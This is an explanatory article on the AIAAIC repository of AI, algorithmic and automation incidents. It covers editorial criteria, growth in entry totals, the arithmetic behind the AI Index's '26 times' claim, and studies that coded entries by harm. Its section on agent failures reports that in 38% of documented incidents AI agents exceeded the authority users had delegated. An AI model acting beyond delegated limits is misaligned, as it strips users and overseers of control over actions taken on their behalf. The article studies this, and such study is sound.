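# The AIAAIC Repository and its counts of AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies

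## What the AIAAIC Repository records and who decides

The AIAAIC Repository is a free online record of incidents and controversies involving artificial intelligence, algorithms or automation. The UK-based initiative that runs it is also called AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Researchers, journalists and policymakers use the repository as a source of cases, and some quote its totals as evidence that harm from AI is rising. The most prominent example is the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (Ngo, 2023) reported that AIAAIC's yearly number of incidents and controversies was 26 times greater in 2021 than in 2012. How useful such a figure is as a measure of harm depends on what qualifies for an entry and who approves it.

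Charlie Pownall started the repository in June 2019. On the website DeepAI, Pownall lists work as a reputation and communications adviser with a special interest in AI. According to *AIAAIC Repository*, a catalogue page of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the repository began as a private, professional project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open, public-interest one. Someone tracking reputational risk has good reason to log a controversy over a product whether or not the product has hurt anyone, and the repository still includes such controversies.

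Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago (2023), in *When Artificial Intelligence Fails*, compared four databases of this kind and interviewed people who ran them. They report that AIAAIC is privately funded and follows a non-profit model. In the interview, AIAAIC said it aimed to supply impartial data and let people draw their own conclusions, and that it took no view on what users do with the data.

### What an entry contains

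Each entry is a row in a Google spreadsheet, with a longer description on AIAAIC's website. According to Jeremy Singer-Vine's summary in beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, each row gives a title, type, year, country, sector, operator and purpose, and links to the description. Rodrigues and colleagues also found fields for the developer, the system's name, the technology, the media trigger, and the risks and harms. Some rows describe a system or dataset rather than an event. Singer-Vine's examples include GPT-4 and Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs of faces.

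*Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) compares AIAAIC's fields with those of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a human-edited collection of alleged AI harms and near harms. To describe harm, AIID had fields for lives lost, total financial cost and overall severity. AIAAIC had two fields for the issues a case raised, one general and one for transparency.

AIAAIC collected data on impacts but reserved them for premium members, who could join for free. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, applicants who supplied certain information could see hidden columns on external and internal impacts, download the full repository, comment on entries and make minor edits. On the spreadsheet's front page, AIAAIC reserves both impact data and topic collections for these members. Non-members who count rows therefore lack the columns that would help most in distinguishing injuries from complaints.

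### Incident, issue and controversy

In November 2023 AIAAIC sorted its entries into four types, which Rodrigues and colleagues reproduce. An *incident* was a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and is, or can lead to, a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. An *issue* was a publicly raised concern about a system's nature or potential impacts, "without evidence of a public incident or recognised harms". *System* covered a technology programme, project or product together with its governance, and *data* covered datasets shown to be inaccurate, biased, overly intrusive or otherwise troublesome. The definition of an incident may have tightened since. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version that covers events that take the form of a disruption or loss, but not events that can lead to one.

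None of the four types is called "controversy", although the word is in the repository's name. The nearest thing to an explanation is in the public submission form, AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. There AIAAIC expresses particular interest in two sorts of case: those with demonstrable harm, and those in which the "actual or perceived opacity" of a system or its governance contributed to a controversy or backlash. So a controversy is a public dispute, and a perception can be enough to start one. (The form also uses "issue" in a looser sense, for the topic of a case, such as privacy or accountability. A reader who meets the word in AIAAIC's material has to check which sense applies.)

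The words "algorithmic" and "automation" widen the scope further. Unlike the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC does not require an AI system to be involved, so a fixed scoring formula or an automated administrative process can qualify even if it doesn't learn from data. "Automation" may have been a later addition, since the AI Incident Database's *Related Work* lists Pownall's collection under a name that includes only "AI" and "Algorithmic". The broad scope is practical because editors can record how a police force's risk score affected people without first deciding whether the score counts as AI. It also means that the repository's total is not a count of AI cases alone.

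### Four entries from the AI Index

Ngo's chapter illustrates the repository with five entries from 2022. Ngo chose them to show a range of ethical problems, so they are not a random sample, but four of them show how broad a range of cases the repository includes.

The clearest case is a March 2022 video in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to tell soldiers to surrender to Russia. It was a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a real person, and *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022) reported at the time that it was a poor one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 198* dates it to 16 March and lists the alleged victims as Zelenskyy, Ukrainian social media users and the Ukrainian public. Others debunked the video quickly, which limits the damage it can have done. It is still an incident on any reasonable definition, because it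 was a sudden public event with an alleged harm.

Intel's student emotion monitoring, from April 2022, counts as an issue in AIAAIC's terms because it was announced and criticized. Intel and Classroom Technologies planned to test software that would judge whether students in online classes were bored, distracted or confused, based on their faces and what they were working on. Protocol's *Intel thinks its AI knows what students think and feel in class* (2022) quotes many critics, including some who doubted that anyone can read emotions from a face, a teacher who compared the system to a panopticon, and a policy analyst who asked whether students could contest a wrong reading. Intel called the work a research proof of concept and had no near-term plans for a product. It had tried the system in a physical classroom, where some teachers found it useful. The article reports no injured student.

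The Gangs Violence Matrix is harder to classify. London's Metropolitan Police kept this database of suspected gang members. Rachel Pain of Mountford Chambers explains that an algorithm supplied a risk score, which influenced how the police and other agencies dealt with the people listed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, investigated in 2018. It accepted the database's purpose but found its use unlawful because the police did not properly distinguish victims of crime from offenders and shared the data too widely. These failings could have distressed a disproportionate number of young black men. According to *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022) by Liberty, the campaign group that brought the case, the police admitted in November 2022 that they had operated the Matrix unlawfully and agreed to take most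 people off it.

The Matrix entry doesn't describe a single event, but its evidence of harm is better than the deepfake's. AIAAIC's definitions of November 2023 suit it poorly. The case developed too slowly to be an incident, and its harms are too well evidenced for it to be an issue, which must lack recognised harms. It would fit under "system", but that label doesn't show whether anyone suffered. Ngo also dates the case to February 2022, when it reached the repository, about four years after the regulator's investigation.

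The September 2022 entry on the company Midjourney concerns the creation of its tool of the same name, which makes images from written descriptions. The entry records no other event. Critics objected that the company had trained the tool on human artists' images without acknowledging the source, and perhaps without permission, and they feared that it would replace those artists. Only the copyright complaint alleges a wrong already done to real people. Ngo notes that critics also attacked other image generators of that year, and that the Index showed only one for brevity.

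Midjourney also shows a problem with counting rows. The repository gives one row to a product trained on millions of images and one to a single clumsy video, so the total weights them equally.

Only the deepfake is what most people would picture on hearing "AI incident". Yet the highlights page of Ngo's chapter is headed "The number of incidents concerning the misuse of AI is rapidly rising", and it mentions "controversies" only in the text below that heading.

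### From news story to entry

Rodrigues and colleagues summarise AIAAIC's editorial process in six steps: detection, assessment, classification, summarisation, approval by the Managing Editor, and publication. Pownall is the Managing Editor.

Editors find cases through Google Alerts, RSS feeds, newsletters and websites, and outsiders submit them through social media or the public form. The form requires an email address and the sender's real name, whereas AIID accepts anonymous reports. The sender must describe the case and its actual or potential impact, and say when it "happened or escalated", where it began and spread, and who developed or ran the system. They must also link to trusted coverage or research. Only the system's name is optional. Because the impact can be potential, a sender can complete every required field for a dispute that has harmed nobody.

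AIAAIC promises to review each submission against the criteria in its user guide. Rodrigues and colleagues report that high-quality mainstream media, such as Reuters or the *Financial Times*, must have covered the case, and that coverage in the technical press alone is not enough. AIAAIC keeps doubtful cases on a pending page. The media coverage requirement may have loosened since. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), which Pownall co-wrote, mentions legal dockets and research reports as further grounds for an AIAAIC report, though these documents may only supplement press coverage.

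An editor then classifies and summarises the case, and the Managing Editor approves it. Ngo left 2022 out of the AI Index's chart because submissions go through "a lengthy vetting process" before AIAAIC fully adds them. A count made too early will therefore miss part of the latest year. Anyone who objects to an entry can write to AIAAIC, which publishes its decision. At least as of November 2023, the Managing Editor alone made the final decision on both new entries and complaints. Rodrigues and colleagues judged that none of the four databases they studied had an explicit, detailed procedure for contesting an entry.

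Contributors share the editing, and AIAAIC invites volunteers. But no published figure shows how many people do the daily work, or how often two of them would agree on whether to admit the same news story and which type to give it. This matters because deciding what belongs in the repository takes so much judgement. If the editors became slightly more lenient from one year to the next, the total would rise and no outsider could tell why.

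Since June 2023, a separate, better documented group of more than 25 volunteers, recruited through an open call, has been building a taxonomy of harms for the repository's cases. Abercrombie and colleagues report that the group meets at least every two weeks, decides by rough consensus, and tests its categories by having several members label the same entry. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, members made over 1,000 annotations on 39 of the more than 1,500 incidents and issues then in the repository. Their software computes Krippendorff's alpha for each incident, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The group expects the average alpha to rise as the taxonomy improves, but never to reach 1.

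Those scores measure agreement on which harms an entry involves. The editors had already accepted all 39 incidents, so even a high alpha wouldn't show how consistently AIAAIC decides what to admit. The group hopes that a wider community will one day classify new incidents as they come in, which would bring classification and admission closer together.

### Whether controversies belong

Abercrombie and colleagues point out that, without legislation and reporting standards, companies and agencies have little incentive to disclose what their systems do wrong, because disclosure exposes them to legal and financial trouble. Outsiders therefore often learn of a controversy before they see proof of harm, which is a reason to record controversies. The Gangs Matrix partly supports this. It was in the repository by February 2022, nine months before the police conceded that they had run it unlawfully,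 but years after a regulator had investigated it.

A category for concerns without a triggering event also makes it possible to record diffuse harms. Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents involving generative AI, drawn from AIID and AIAAIC, and warn that a definition built on single events will miss damage that accumulates, such as a slow loss of critical thinking or harm to the climate. The public reaction can also be worth studying for its own sake. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 AIID incidents and argue that controversies reveal what a society expects of those responsible, and that the absence of an expected controversy is informative too.

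However, a total that includes controversies may partly measure public attention. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that incident repositories depend on media coverage and voluntary submissions, without mandatory disclosure or validation. AIAAIC depends on the media even more, because it has required mainstream coverage for entry. Li and colleagues expect the press to over-report sensational and easily understood cases, especially deepfakes, and to under-report problems in design and development or the concealed use of AI at work. Unlike an incident, which requires something to have happened, a controversy can arise because a newspaper ran a story, and more newspapers run stories about AI when it is in fashion.

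Defenders can answer that leaving out controversies would not fix this, because AIID draws on the same press and Richards and colleagues say that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics. Defenders can also point out that much goes unreported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that AIID and the OECD's automated news monitor both pick up reports that are not discrete incidents, but says that even an overcount is probably a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm.

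The answer is fair for the level of harm, though the framework makes the point about those two databases and not about AIAAIC, whose remit is wider. It is a much weaker defence of a trend, because a lower bound can rise steeply while actual harm stays flat, if journalists write more or editors admit more entries. The better defence is that AIAAIC labels its entries by type, so a careful user can exclude issues and systems and count only incidents. That would rightly remove the Intel entry from a count of harms, but it would also remove the Gangs Matrix, even though a regulator found its use unlawful and the police later admitted this.

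## How the number of entries has grown

Published totals for the AIAAIC Repository roughly doubled in three years, from more than 700 entries in August 2021 to 1,420 in September 2024. The AI Index's figure of "26 times" is much larger, partly because it compares the annual count for 2012 with that for 2021, while the published totals are cumulative.

### Cumulative totals

AIAAIC doesn't seem to publish regular totals, so the repository's growth has to be traced through figures quoted in other documents. The earliest figure that can be dated is "700+ negative events since 2012", from Influence Online's *Getting to grips with AI black boxes*, a short piece for public relations professionals published on 10 August 2021. beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, which is undated, quotes an AIAAIC notice of "1,000+ incidents and controversies". If the total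 only ever grew, the notice must date from between August 2021 and July 2024, when Abercrombie and colleagues gave the figure as "1,500+ incidents and issues". A straight line between the 2021 and 2024 totals crosses 1,000 in about September 2022, but AIAAIC could have left the notice up long after that. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives more exact figures of 1,009 incidents and 411 issues as of September 2024.

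No separate, clearly dated AIAAIC total for 2026 appears to be in print. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) mention "over 2,000 real-world incidents" in passing in their March paper, *When AI Fails, What Works?*, but they attach the number to AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms. The taxonomy's own paper says 1,500+, so it's unclear what they counted or when. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the repository as it stood on 8 September 2026 with AIID, and they report a combined 2,872 incidents since January 2016. Subtracting AIID's own total wouldn't give AIAAIC's share, because a case in both databases appears only once in the merged set.

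| Date | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2021 | 700+ "negative events" | Influence Online |
| Undated, probably between August 2021 and July 2024 | 1,000+ incidents and controversies | beSpacific |
| July 2024 | 1,500+ incidents and issues | Abercrombie and colleagues |
| September 2024 | 1,420 (1,009 incidents and 411 issues) | Agarwal and Nene |
| March 2026 (date of the paper, not of the count) | "over 2,000" incidents | Popchanovska and colleagues |

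The totals for July and September 2024 are inconsistent. The September total of 1,420 (1,009 plus 411) is at least 80 below the "1,500+" given for July, although both papers say they are counting incidents and issues. Neither explains the difference. Entry numbers don't resolve it, since Agarwal and Nene cite an entry numbered AIAAIC1724, about 300 above their own total. A gap of about 5% hardly affects the long-run trend, but it makes small changes between two of these totals meaningless. The September figure is still the latest dated AIAAIC total.

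### The arithmetic of "26 times"

Ngo's chart in the AI Index covers 2012 to 2021 and prints a value for only one year, 260 incidents and controversies in 2021. The text adds that this was 26 times the 2012 figure, so the count for 2012 must have been 10. (A count of 9 would give a ratio of 29, and 11 would give 24.) There are nine yearly steps between 2012 and 2021, so the average annual growth factor is

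$$\left(\frac{260}{10}\right)^{1/9} = 26^{1/9} \approx 1.44$$

or about 44% a year. At that rate the count doubles every $\ln 2 / \ln 1.436 \approx 1.9$ years.

The ratio is very sensitive to the 2012 count because that count is so small. If editors had found ten more cases from 2012, the ratio would have dropped from 26 to 13, while ten more from 2021 would only have raised it to 27. The annual growth rate is less sensitive because it spreads the change over nine years. With 20 cases in 2012 instead of 10, growth would still be 33% a year. The annual rate is therefore a better single number to quote from this chart than the ratio.

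Chance also matters when the count is this small. If cases come to light at random around a steady underlying rate, a year with 10 of them is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate anywhere from about 5 to 18. If the 2021 count is held at 260, the ratio could be anywhere from 14 to 54. This range does not account for cases the editors may have missed.

Ngo attributed the rise to the spread of AI and a growing awareness of its misuse, but cautioned that tracking had also improved, so older incidents may be underreported. Stanford HAI's *2023 State of AI in 14 Charts* (2023), a summary from the institute that publishes the AI Index, repeats the figure of 26 and both reasons under the heading "More AI, More Problems", but leaves out the caution about older incidents.

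### What bends the curve

The count for any year equals the number of eligible events multiplied by the share of them that AIAAIC records. The ratio of 26 is therefore the growth in events multiplied by the growth in that share. If, for illustration, eligible events grew by 20% a year, they would multiply by about 5.2 over nine years, and the recorded share would have to grow about fivefold, say from 10% to 50%, to produce the ratio of 26. Nobody appears to have measured the share for any year, so the same chart could result from very different trends in harm.

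Voluntary reports in aviation have a similar problem. NASA states that the reports in its Aviation Safety Reporting System cannot show how often incidents happen overall or give a stable trend, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes.

AIAAIC's late start almost certainly made the share grow. Pownall began the repository in June 2019, so every event from before then was backfilled, meaning that editors added it after the year in which it happened. Editors who follow news alerts catch a new case as it breaks, but they have to search for an old one, often without knowing that it exists. This makes the early bars too low and the slope too steep. The curve can also flatten later without any change in the world, as editors fill in the early years.

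The choice of year for each entry can make the growth look even steeper. AIAAIC's website lists entries by the year they were added, according to the notice that beSpacific quotes. Ngo can't have used that rule for the whole chart, because it would leave nothing before 2019, and the chapter doesn't explain which date it used instead. If the chart counts some old cases in the year AIAAIC noticed them, as Ngo's list of examples does with the Gangs Violence Matrix, this lowered the early counts and raised the late ones. Incidents are also hard to date. Allmendinger and colleagues found a date for the start of the harm in only 4,276 of 9,001 incidents from AIAAIC, AIID and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). For the others, they used the date under which the database listed the incident.

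Vetting delay has the opposite effect, making the last bar too low and the slope too shallow. Ngo avoided the worst of this by leaving out 2022, but the chart uses the repository as it stood in 2022, when some cases from late 2021 may still have been awaiting vetting. If so, the count of 260 for 2021 is slightly low. This error is probably small compared with the effect of backfilling, because ten more cases in 2021 would barely change the ratio.

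Wider use of AI also steepens the curve, and this part of the growth reflects a real increase in total harm. When more people use more systems, there are more failures and more abuse, even if each system becomes safer. The AI Index chart doesn't divide the count by any measure of use, so it can't show whether AI has become more dangerous per use.

Growing press attention also raises the count, even without any increase in harm. Under AIAAIC's rule on mainstream coverage, a case that only a trade magazine would have noticed in 2012 could qualify in 2021, because national newspapers had by then hired people to write about algorithms. Reporters' vocabulary has probably changed too. They may now call something an AI failure that they once called a computer error, which makes it easier for AIAAIC's editors to find. Repeated coverage of one event, however, shouldn't inflate the count much. Abercrombie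 and colleagues estimate that the 1,500 or so entries are based on more than 10,000 media, research, legal and other reports, around seven for each, so AIAAIC is clearly grouping stories into cases.

The OECD's AIM finds and classifies news reports largely by machine. The OECD observes there that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That fits the idea that a good part of the growth in incident reports comes from the growth in AI coverage. But the share could fall even if harm were rising fast, because AI news also includes product launches and funding rounds, and coverage of those could be growing faster. AIM's scope also differs from AIAAIC's.

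Editorial effort can make the count grow faster or slower. More volunteers, or a broader idea of what belongs, would speed it up. Agarwal and Nene object to two entries on data centres, one about smog from the gas turbines at an xAI site and one about industrial waste from a Microsoft site, arguing that no AI application caused the harm. They also doubt that a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft meets the OECD's definition of an incident. AIAAIC could reply that its remit has always been wider than the OECD's, and that smog harms people regardless of what the turbines power. But if editors rarely considered such cases when they backfilled 2012, entries like these raise the recent counts more than the early ones. The three entries have high entry numbers (1724, 1695 and 1561), which suggests that they were added late.

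Limited editorial capacity would slow the repository's growth, and there are signs of this after 2021. The total rose from 700 entries in August 2021 to 1,420 in September 2024, or about 235 net additions a year. Using the July 2024 figure of 1,500 gives about 275. Both rates are close to the 260 additions that Ngo reported for 2021 alone. If annual additions had kept growing by 44% from there, the total would have passed 2,200 by September 2024. The comparison is rough because the totals are rounded and new additions include some backfilled cases, but rounding cannot explain a gap this large.

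By contrast, Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incident reports in AIID's data rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. The events AIAAIC covers probably did not stay flat over that period, which includes the launch of ChatGPT. More likely, AIAAIC was adding about as many cases as its editors could handle, with one Managing Editor approving each of them. Stricter admission could also explain the flat totals, and the published counts aren't enough to tell which happened.

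### The AI Index's change of source

The AI Index has since switched the source of its incident series from AIAAIC to AIID. It had done so by its 2025 edition, because Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) credits its figures to AIID by way of that edition. It probably switched a year earlier, in the 2024 edition. Baselight's *Number Of AI Incidents And Controversies, 2012–2021 (AI Index, 2023)*, a data platform's copy of Our World in Data's older dataset, has a ten-row table of "incidents and controversies" that matches Ngo's ten years. A second table on the same page has twelve rows and gives the number of AI incidents, with no mention of controversies. Twelve years starting in 2012 would end in 2023, the last full year before the 2024 edition.

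The AIID counts are lower. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026), citing the 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Index, gives 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, which are annual rises of 56% and 55%. At Booth's growth rate of 50% a year, the 2024 figure implies about 100 incidents in 2022, less than half of AIAAIC's count for 2021.

Our World in Data kept "incidents and controversies" in the title of its 2025 chart of the new data, although AIID doesn't have a category for controversies. The two examples under the title, the Zelenskyy deepfake and the monitoring of calls in American prisons, are also the ones that Ngo used to introduce the AIAAIC figures in 2023. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), the April 2026 update, replaces the examples and correctly describes the series as incidents in which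 AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, but its title still mentions controversies.

The 2023 chart counts AIAAIC's entries and the newer one counts AIID's incidents, which are admitted under different rules, but a reader could easily mistake the two for a single series. Joining them produces a false fall of 10%, from 260 cases in 2021 to 233 in 2024, and a false fall of 43% between 2021 and 2023. It can also exaggerate growth, since going from AIAAIC's 10 in 2012 to AIID's 362 in 2025 gives a 36-fold increase that no database recorded.

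Joining them is unnecessary because the AIID series also starts in 2012, though it is also weak on old cases. Our World in Data warns that AIID keeps updating its figures, including those for past years, so a growth rate should come from a single edition of the data.

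## What studies of the entries found about sectors, technologies and harms

Several research teams have coded samples of AIAAIC entries to identify the harms they describe. The most detailed study of recent entries, *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), covers 202 privacy and ethics cases from 2023 and 2024. Fake or non-consensual content was the most common type, at 39%, and fewer than half of the cases involved concrete harm. Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of the whole repository by sector, technology or country over several years, so the existing studies don't show trends.

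### The repository's own harms taxonomy

The volunteer group behind AIAAIC's taxonomy defines harm as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties" that results from using an AI, algorithmic or automation system. The version Abercrombie and colleagues published in 2024 has nine harm types, divided into 69 specific harms.

| Harm type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Loss of control over one's decisions, identity or creative output |
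| Physical | Injury, death, worsening health, damage to property |
| Psychological | Damage to mental health, including addiction, harassment and trauma |
| Reputational | Defamation, loss of trust |
| Financial and business | Lost money or livelihood, disrupted operations, leaked business secrets |
| Human rights and civil liberties | Discrimination, loss of privacy, liberty, benefits or due process |
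| Societal and cultural | Damage to communities, including false information and job losses |
| Political and economic | Manipulation of political beliefs, damage to institutions and public services |
| Environmental | Direct or indirect damage to the environment |

An entry can have any number of harms, and annotators mark each one as actual or potential. A harm is actual if the public sources explicitly state that it happened, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. Some specific harms are defined broadly. "Breach of ethics/values/norms", for example, includes violations that are only perceived, so an entry could be marked with an actual harm even if nobody was injured.

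The group based its first draft on earlier taxonomies, human rights charters and a survey of about 50 people who use the repository. For the annotation tests, it picked some entries at random and others because they clearly differed from one another. Annotators chose harms from menus that displayed the definitions, and the group used their disagreements and comments to adjust the taxonomy each week. Abercrombie and colleagues don't report how much the annotators agreed after these changes, and nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy when they published it. They also don't report how the repository's entries divide among the nine types, so the taxonomy doesn't yet show which harms are common.

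For example, in a 2025 entry, an AI weapons detector at a Baltimore-area high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Under AIAAIC's definitions, the clearest actual harm is the loss of the right to liberty and security, which belongs to the human rights type. The student was unhurt, but the police were armed, so bodily injury is at most a potential harm. Trauma would be an actual harm only if a source stated that the student had suffered it.

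Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded the same case with their own scheme for harm to children. They put the harm to the student under autonomy and used human rights only for the wider effect on the population. Both codings are reasonable, but because they differ, counts of "autonomy harms" under the two schemes can't be compared.

### Privacy and ethics cases from 2023 and 2024

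For *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, researchers downloaded the 622 AIAAIC entries that had occurrence dates in 2023 or 2024, as of 23 September 2024. They kept the 210 that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy issues (126) or ethical issues (84). They removed 11 duplicates, added six newer cases and dropped three that had no verified harm, risk or public concern, which left 202. Two researchers coded the cases independently, in weekly batches, and settled disagreements by discussion. The paper reports no agreement statistic, so it's hard to tell how much the results depend on who did the coding.

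| Question | Main answers, as shares of the 202 cases |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Fake or non-consensual content, including impersonation, 39%; reuse of data to run AI features, 16%; problematic implementation, 15%; reuse of data for training, 14% |
| What caused it? | Organisational decisions, 58%; individual people, mostly by abusing AI tools, 34%; technical faults or bias, 12% |
| Who was responsible? | Developers and their systems, 38%; organisations and governments that adopted AI, 29%; end users, 26% |
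| Who disclosed it? | Media, authorities and researchers, 53%; victims and the public, 38%; developers, adopters and data holders, 6%; whistleblowers and ethical hackers, 2% |
| What followed? | Criticism or backlash, 55%; concrete harm, 45%; sanctions or corrections, 37% |

The shares can add up to more than 100% because a case can have several codes.

The 45% figure is the most relevant to whether AIAAIC's totals measure harm. In this sample, more cases led to criticism than to concrete harm. One case that led to criticism was South Korea's plan for AI textbooks, which the government delayed after more than 56,000 parents opposed it. The researchers coded its cause as a lack of trust in AI.

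The researchers also describe the low share of concrete harm as "a notable shift in impact patterns", but the study doesn't support this because it has no earlier entries to compare with. They were comparing their cases with harms discussed in earlier literature. AIAAIC has long included controversies, so entries from 2019 might have shown a similar share of concrete harm.

The choice of sample also shaped the results. The most common specific cause was a lack of informed consent or transparency, at 40%, which is unsurprising because most of the cases already had a privacy label. AIAAIC's reliance on press coverage also affects the disclosure figures. If a company reports a fault to a regulator and the press doesn't cover it, AIAAIC's editors won't find it. The 6% is therefore a share of publicised cases and doesn't measure how often companies disclose their own failures.

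To check what their selection had missed, the researchers read 20 random entries without a privacy or ethics label and found that 12 fitted the study's definitions. They argue that this matters little, since the 12 showed the same patterns as the main sample. That argument supports the list of categories well, but the percentages only weakly. If 60% of the 412 unlabelled entries qualified, the study left out about 250 cases, more than it included, though a sample of 20 is so small that the number could be anywhere from about 160 to 320. The counts are safer to use as minimums. For example, there were at least 78 publicised cases of fake or non-consensual content in under two years.

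### AIAAIC entries in the OWASP test

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, ranks the ten most important risks for applications built on large language models by expert vote. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the vote with 6,639 labelled incidents. AIAAIC supplied 342 of these, or 5%, and three databases of software vulnerabilities supplied the rest. Lambros and Wilson, who lead the OWASP list, give no rule for choosing the 342.

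Three language models assigned each incident to one of 20 candidate risks or marked it as out of scope. After statistical corrections, misinformation ranked second by number of incidents but 13th in the expert vote. Lambros and Wilson attribute the high rank to the large volume of deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation in AIAAIC.

That is a large effect for 5% of the data, and its labels are the least reliable part of the study. Lambros and Wilson checked 323 labels by hand to see how often the language models were right, but all 323 came from the vulnerability databases. For AIAAIC, they started their statistical model from the assumption that a label was right half the time on average. For 16 of the 20 risks, they also assumed that the language models had found only about 1% of the true AIAAIC cases. On their own, these assumptions would turn one AIAAIC label into about 50 estimated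 incidents ($0.5 / 0.01 = 50$). If misinformation is one of the 16, its high rank may come more from the assumptions than from the entries.

The categories also overlap. A political deepfake could count as misinformation, as the use of AI as a weapon, or as an attack that uses video to get around safety filters. A single reviewer checked 1,200 incidents from the whole collection and overruled the models' consensus on 553 of them. Outsiders can't easily recheck the AIAAIC part because the published labels don't include AIAAIC's entry numbers.

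The models classified 2,394 incidents, more than a third of the total, as out of scope. At least 2,052 of these must have come from the vulnerability databases, because AIAAIC supplied only 342 incidents. The total therefore does not show how much of AIAAIC is unrelated to language models.

### Failures of AI agents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, report much better agreement between coders. They studied 695 incidents in which an AI agent, a system that works towards a user's goals with some autonomy, failed in its dealings with people. The incidents came from 950 candidates, 641 from AIAAIC and 309 from AIID. The team found the candidates by searching for the names of agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles.

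Two researchers screened and coded the incidents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is read the same way as Krippendorff's alpha. On test samples, kappa was 0.85 for which incidents to include, 0.74 to 0.93 for the type of failure, and 0.95 for the agent's level of autonomy. In 38% of the incidents the agent went beyond what the user had delegated, and in 32% people couldn't tell where information had come from. Autonomy was low in 65% of the incidents, meaning the user took part at each step, as in a conversation with a chatbot.

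Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search found roughly three quarters of the relevant incidents and missed about 230. They state that their counts describe publicly documented failures, not how often agents fail in use.

In their data, the repository had 2,249 records on 17 June 2026, compared with 1,420 in September 2024. If the two counts cover the same types of entry, AIAAIC added about 470 a year in between. It added 235 to 275 a year from 2021 to 2024, so growth seems to have sped up.

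Other recent studies draw mostly on different databases. AIAAIC supplied only 141 of the 1,331 incidents that Jiao and colleagues coded, and Allmendinger and colleagues took 6,129 of their 9,001 incidents from the OECD's monitor.

### Two earlier studies

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, used AIAAIC to show the different ways AI fails to work. They started with more than 800 cases and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021, or at most 35%. Each case they kept had to involve technology presented as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and the reported harm had to result from that technology failing. The team tagged the cases in several rounds, meeting between rounds to merge and regroup the tags. The small share of cases kept suggests that, even before the generative AI boom, much of the repository was about something other than malfunctioning AI.

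Burema and colleagues (2023) analysed 125 incidents in policing, education, politics, healthcare and the car industry. They found that some ethical problems occur across sectors, while others arise from a sector's existing structures and activities. It isn't clear whether the incidents came from AIAAIC. Abercrombie and colleagues, who summarise this study and Raji's, credit AIAAIC as the source of Raji's incidents but name no source for Burema's. A connection is plausible, because one of Burema's co-authors, Djalel Benbouzid, also worked on AIAAIC's taxonomy. Even if the incidents did come from AIAAIC, a study of five chosen sectors can't show each sector's share of the repository.

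### Why there is no trend by sector, technology or country

AIAAIC's spreadsheet has columns for year, sector, country and technology, so a table of entries by sector and year should be easy to produce, but none seems to have been published. Yearly counts of generative AI and deepfake entries also seem to be unpublished. Deepfake entries probably increased as image and voice generators became cheap and widely available, but none of these studies measures the increase. The 39% share combines 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show any change between those years.

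That figure is not comparable with the sample from Raji and colleagues. Their filter would exclude a deepfake that fools people, because the technology worked as intended, while the 2025 study tends to include such deepfakes through its privacy and ethics labels. Comparing the two samples would therefore show a surge in deepfakes after 2021 even if the mix of entries had never changed.

Changes in AIAAIC's own categories cause a similar problem. The harms taxonomy's developers expect to keep revising it as new entries arrive, and the 2025 study criticizes the repository's inconsistent terminology. Anyone who counts "privacy" entries by year may partly be counting changes in how editors use the word. Coding a random sample of entries from each year with one fixed set of definitions would fix this. A sample of about 100 entries a year would estimate each category's share to within roughly ten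 percentage points, enough to detect a rise from 10% to 40%.

Even that would show only how the repository had changed, because press coverage affects each sector's share. Suppose police forces and warehouses each caused 1,000 harmful events a year, and AIAAIC picked up 10% of the police cases but only 1% of the warehouse cases because newspapers covered them less. The repository would gain 100 police entries and 10 warehouse entries, and policing would seem to account for 91% of the harm. If Li and colleagues are right that the press over-reports deepfakes, fake content's share of all AI harm is probably lower than its share of these entries. Shares by country would have the same problem, because the repository would miss most of the harm in places that the editors' news sources cover poorly.

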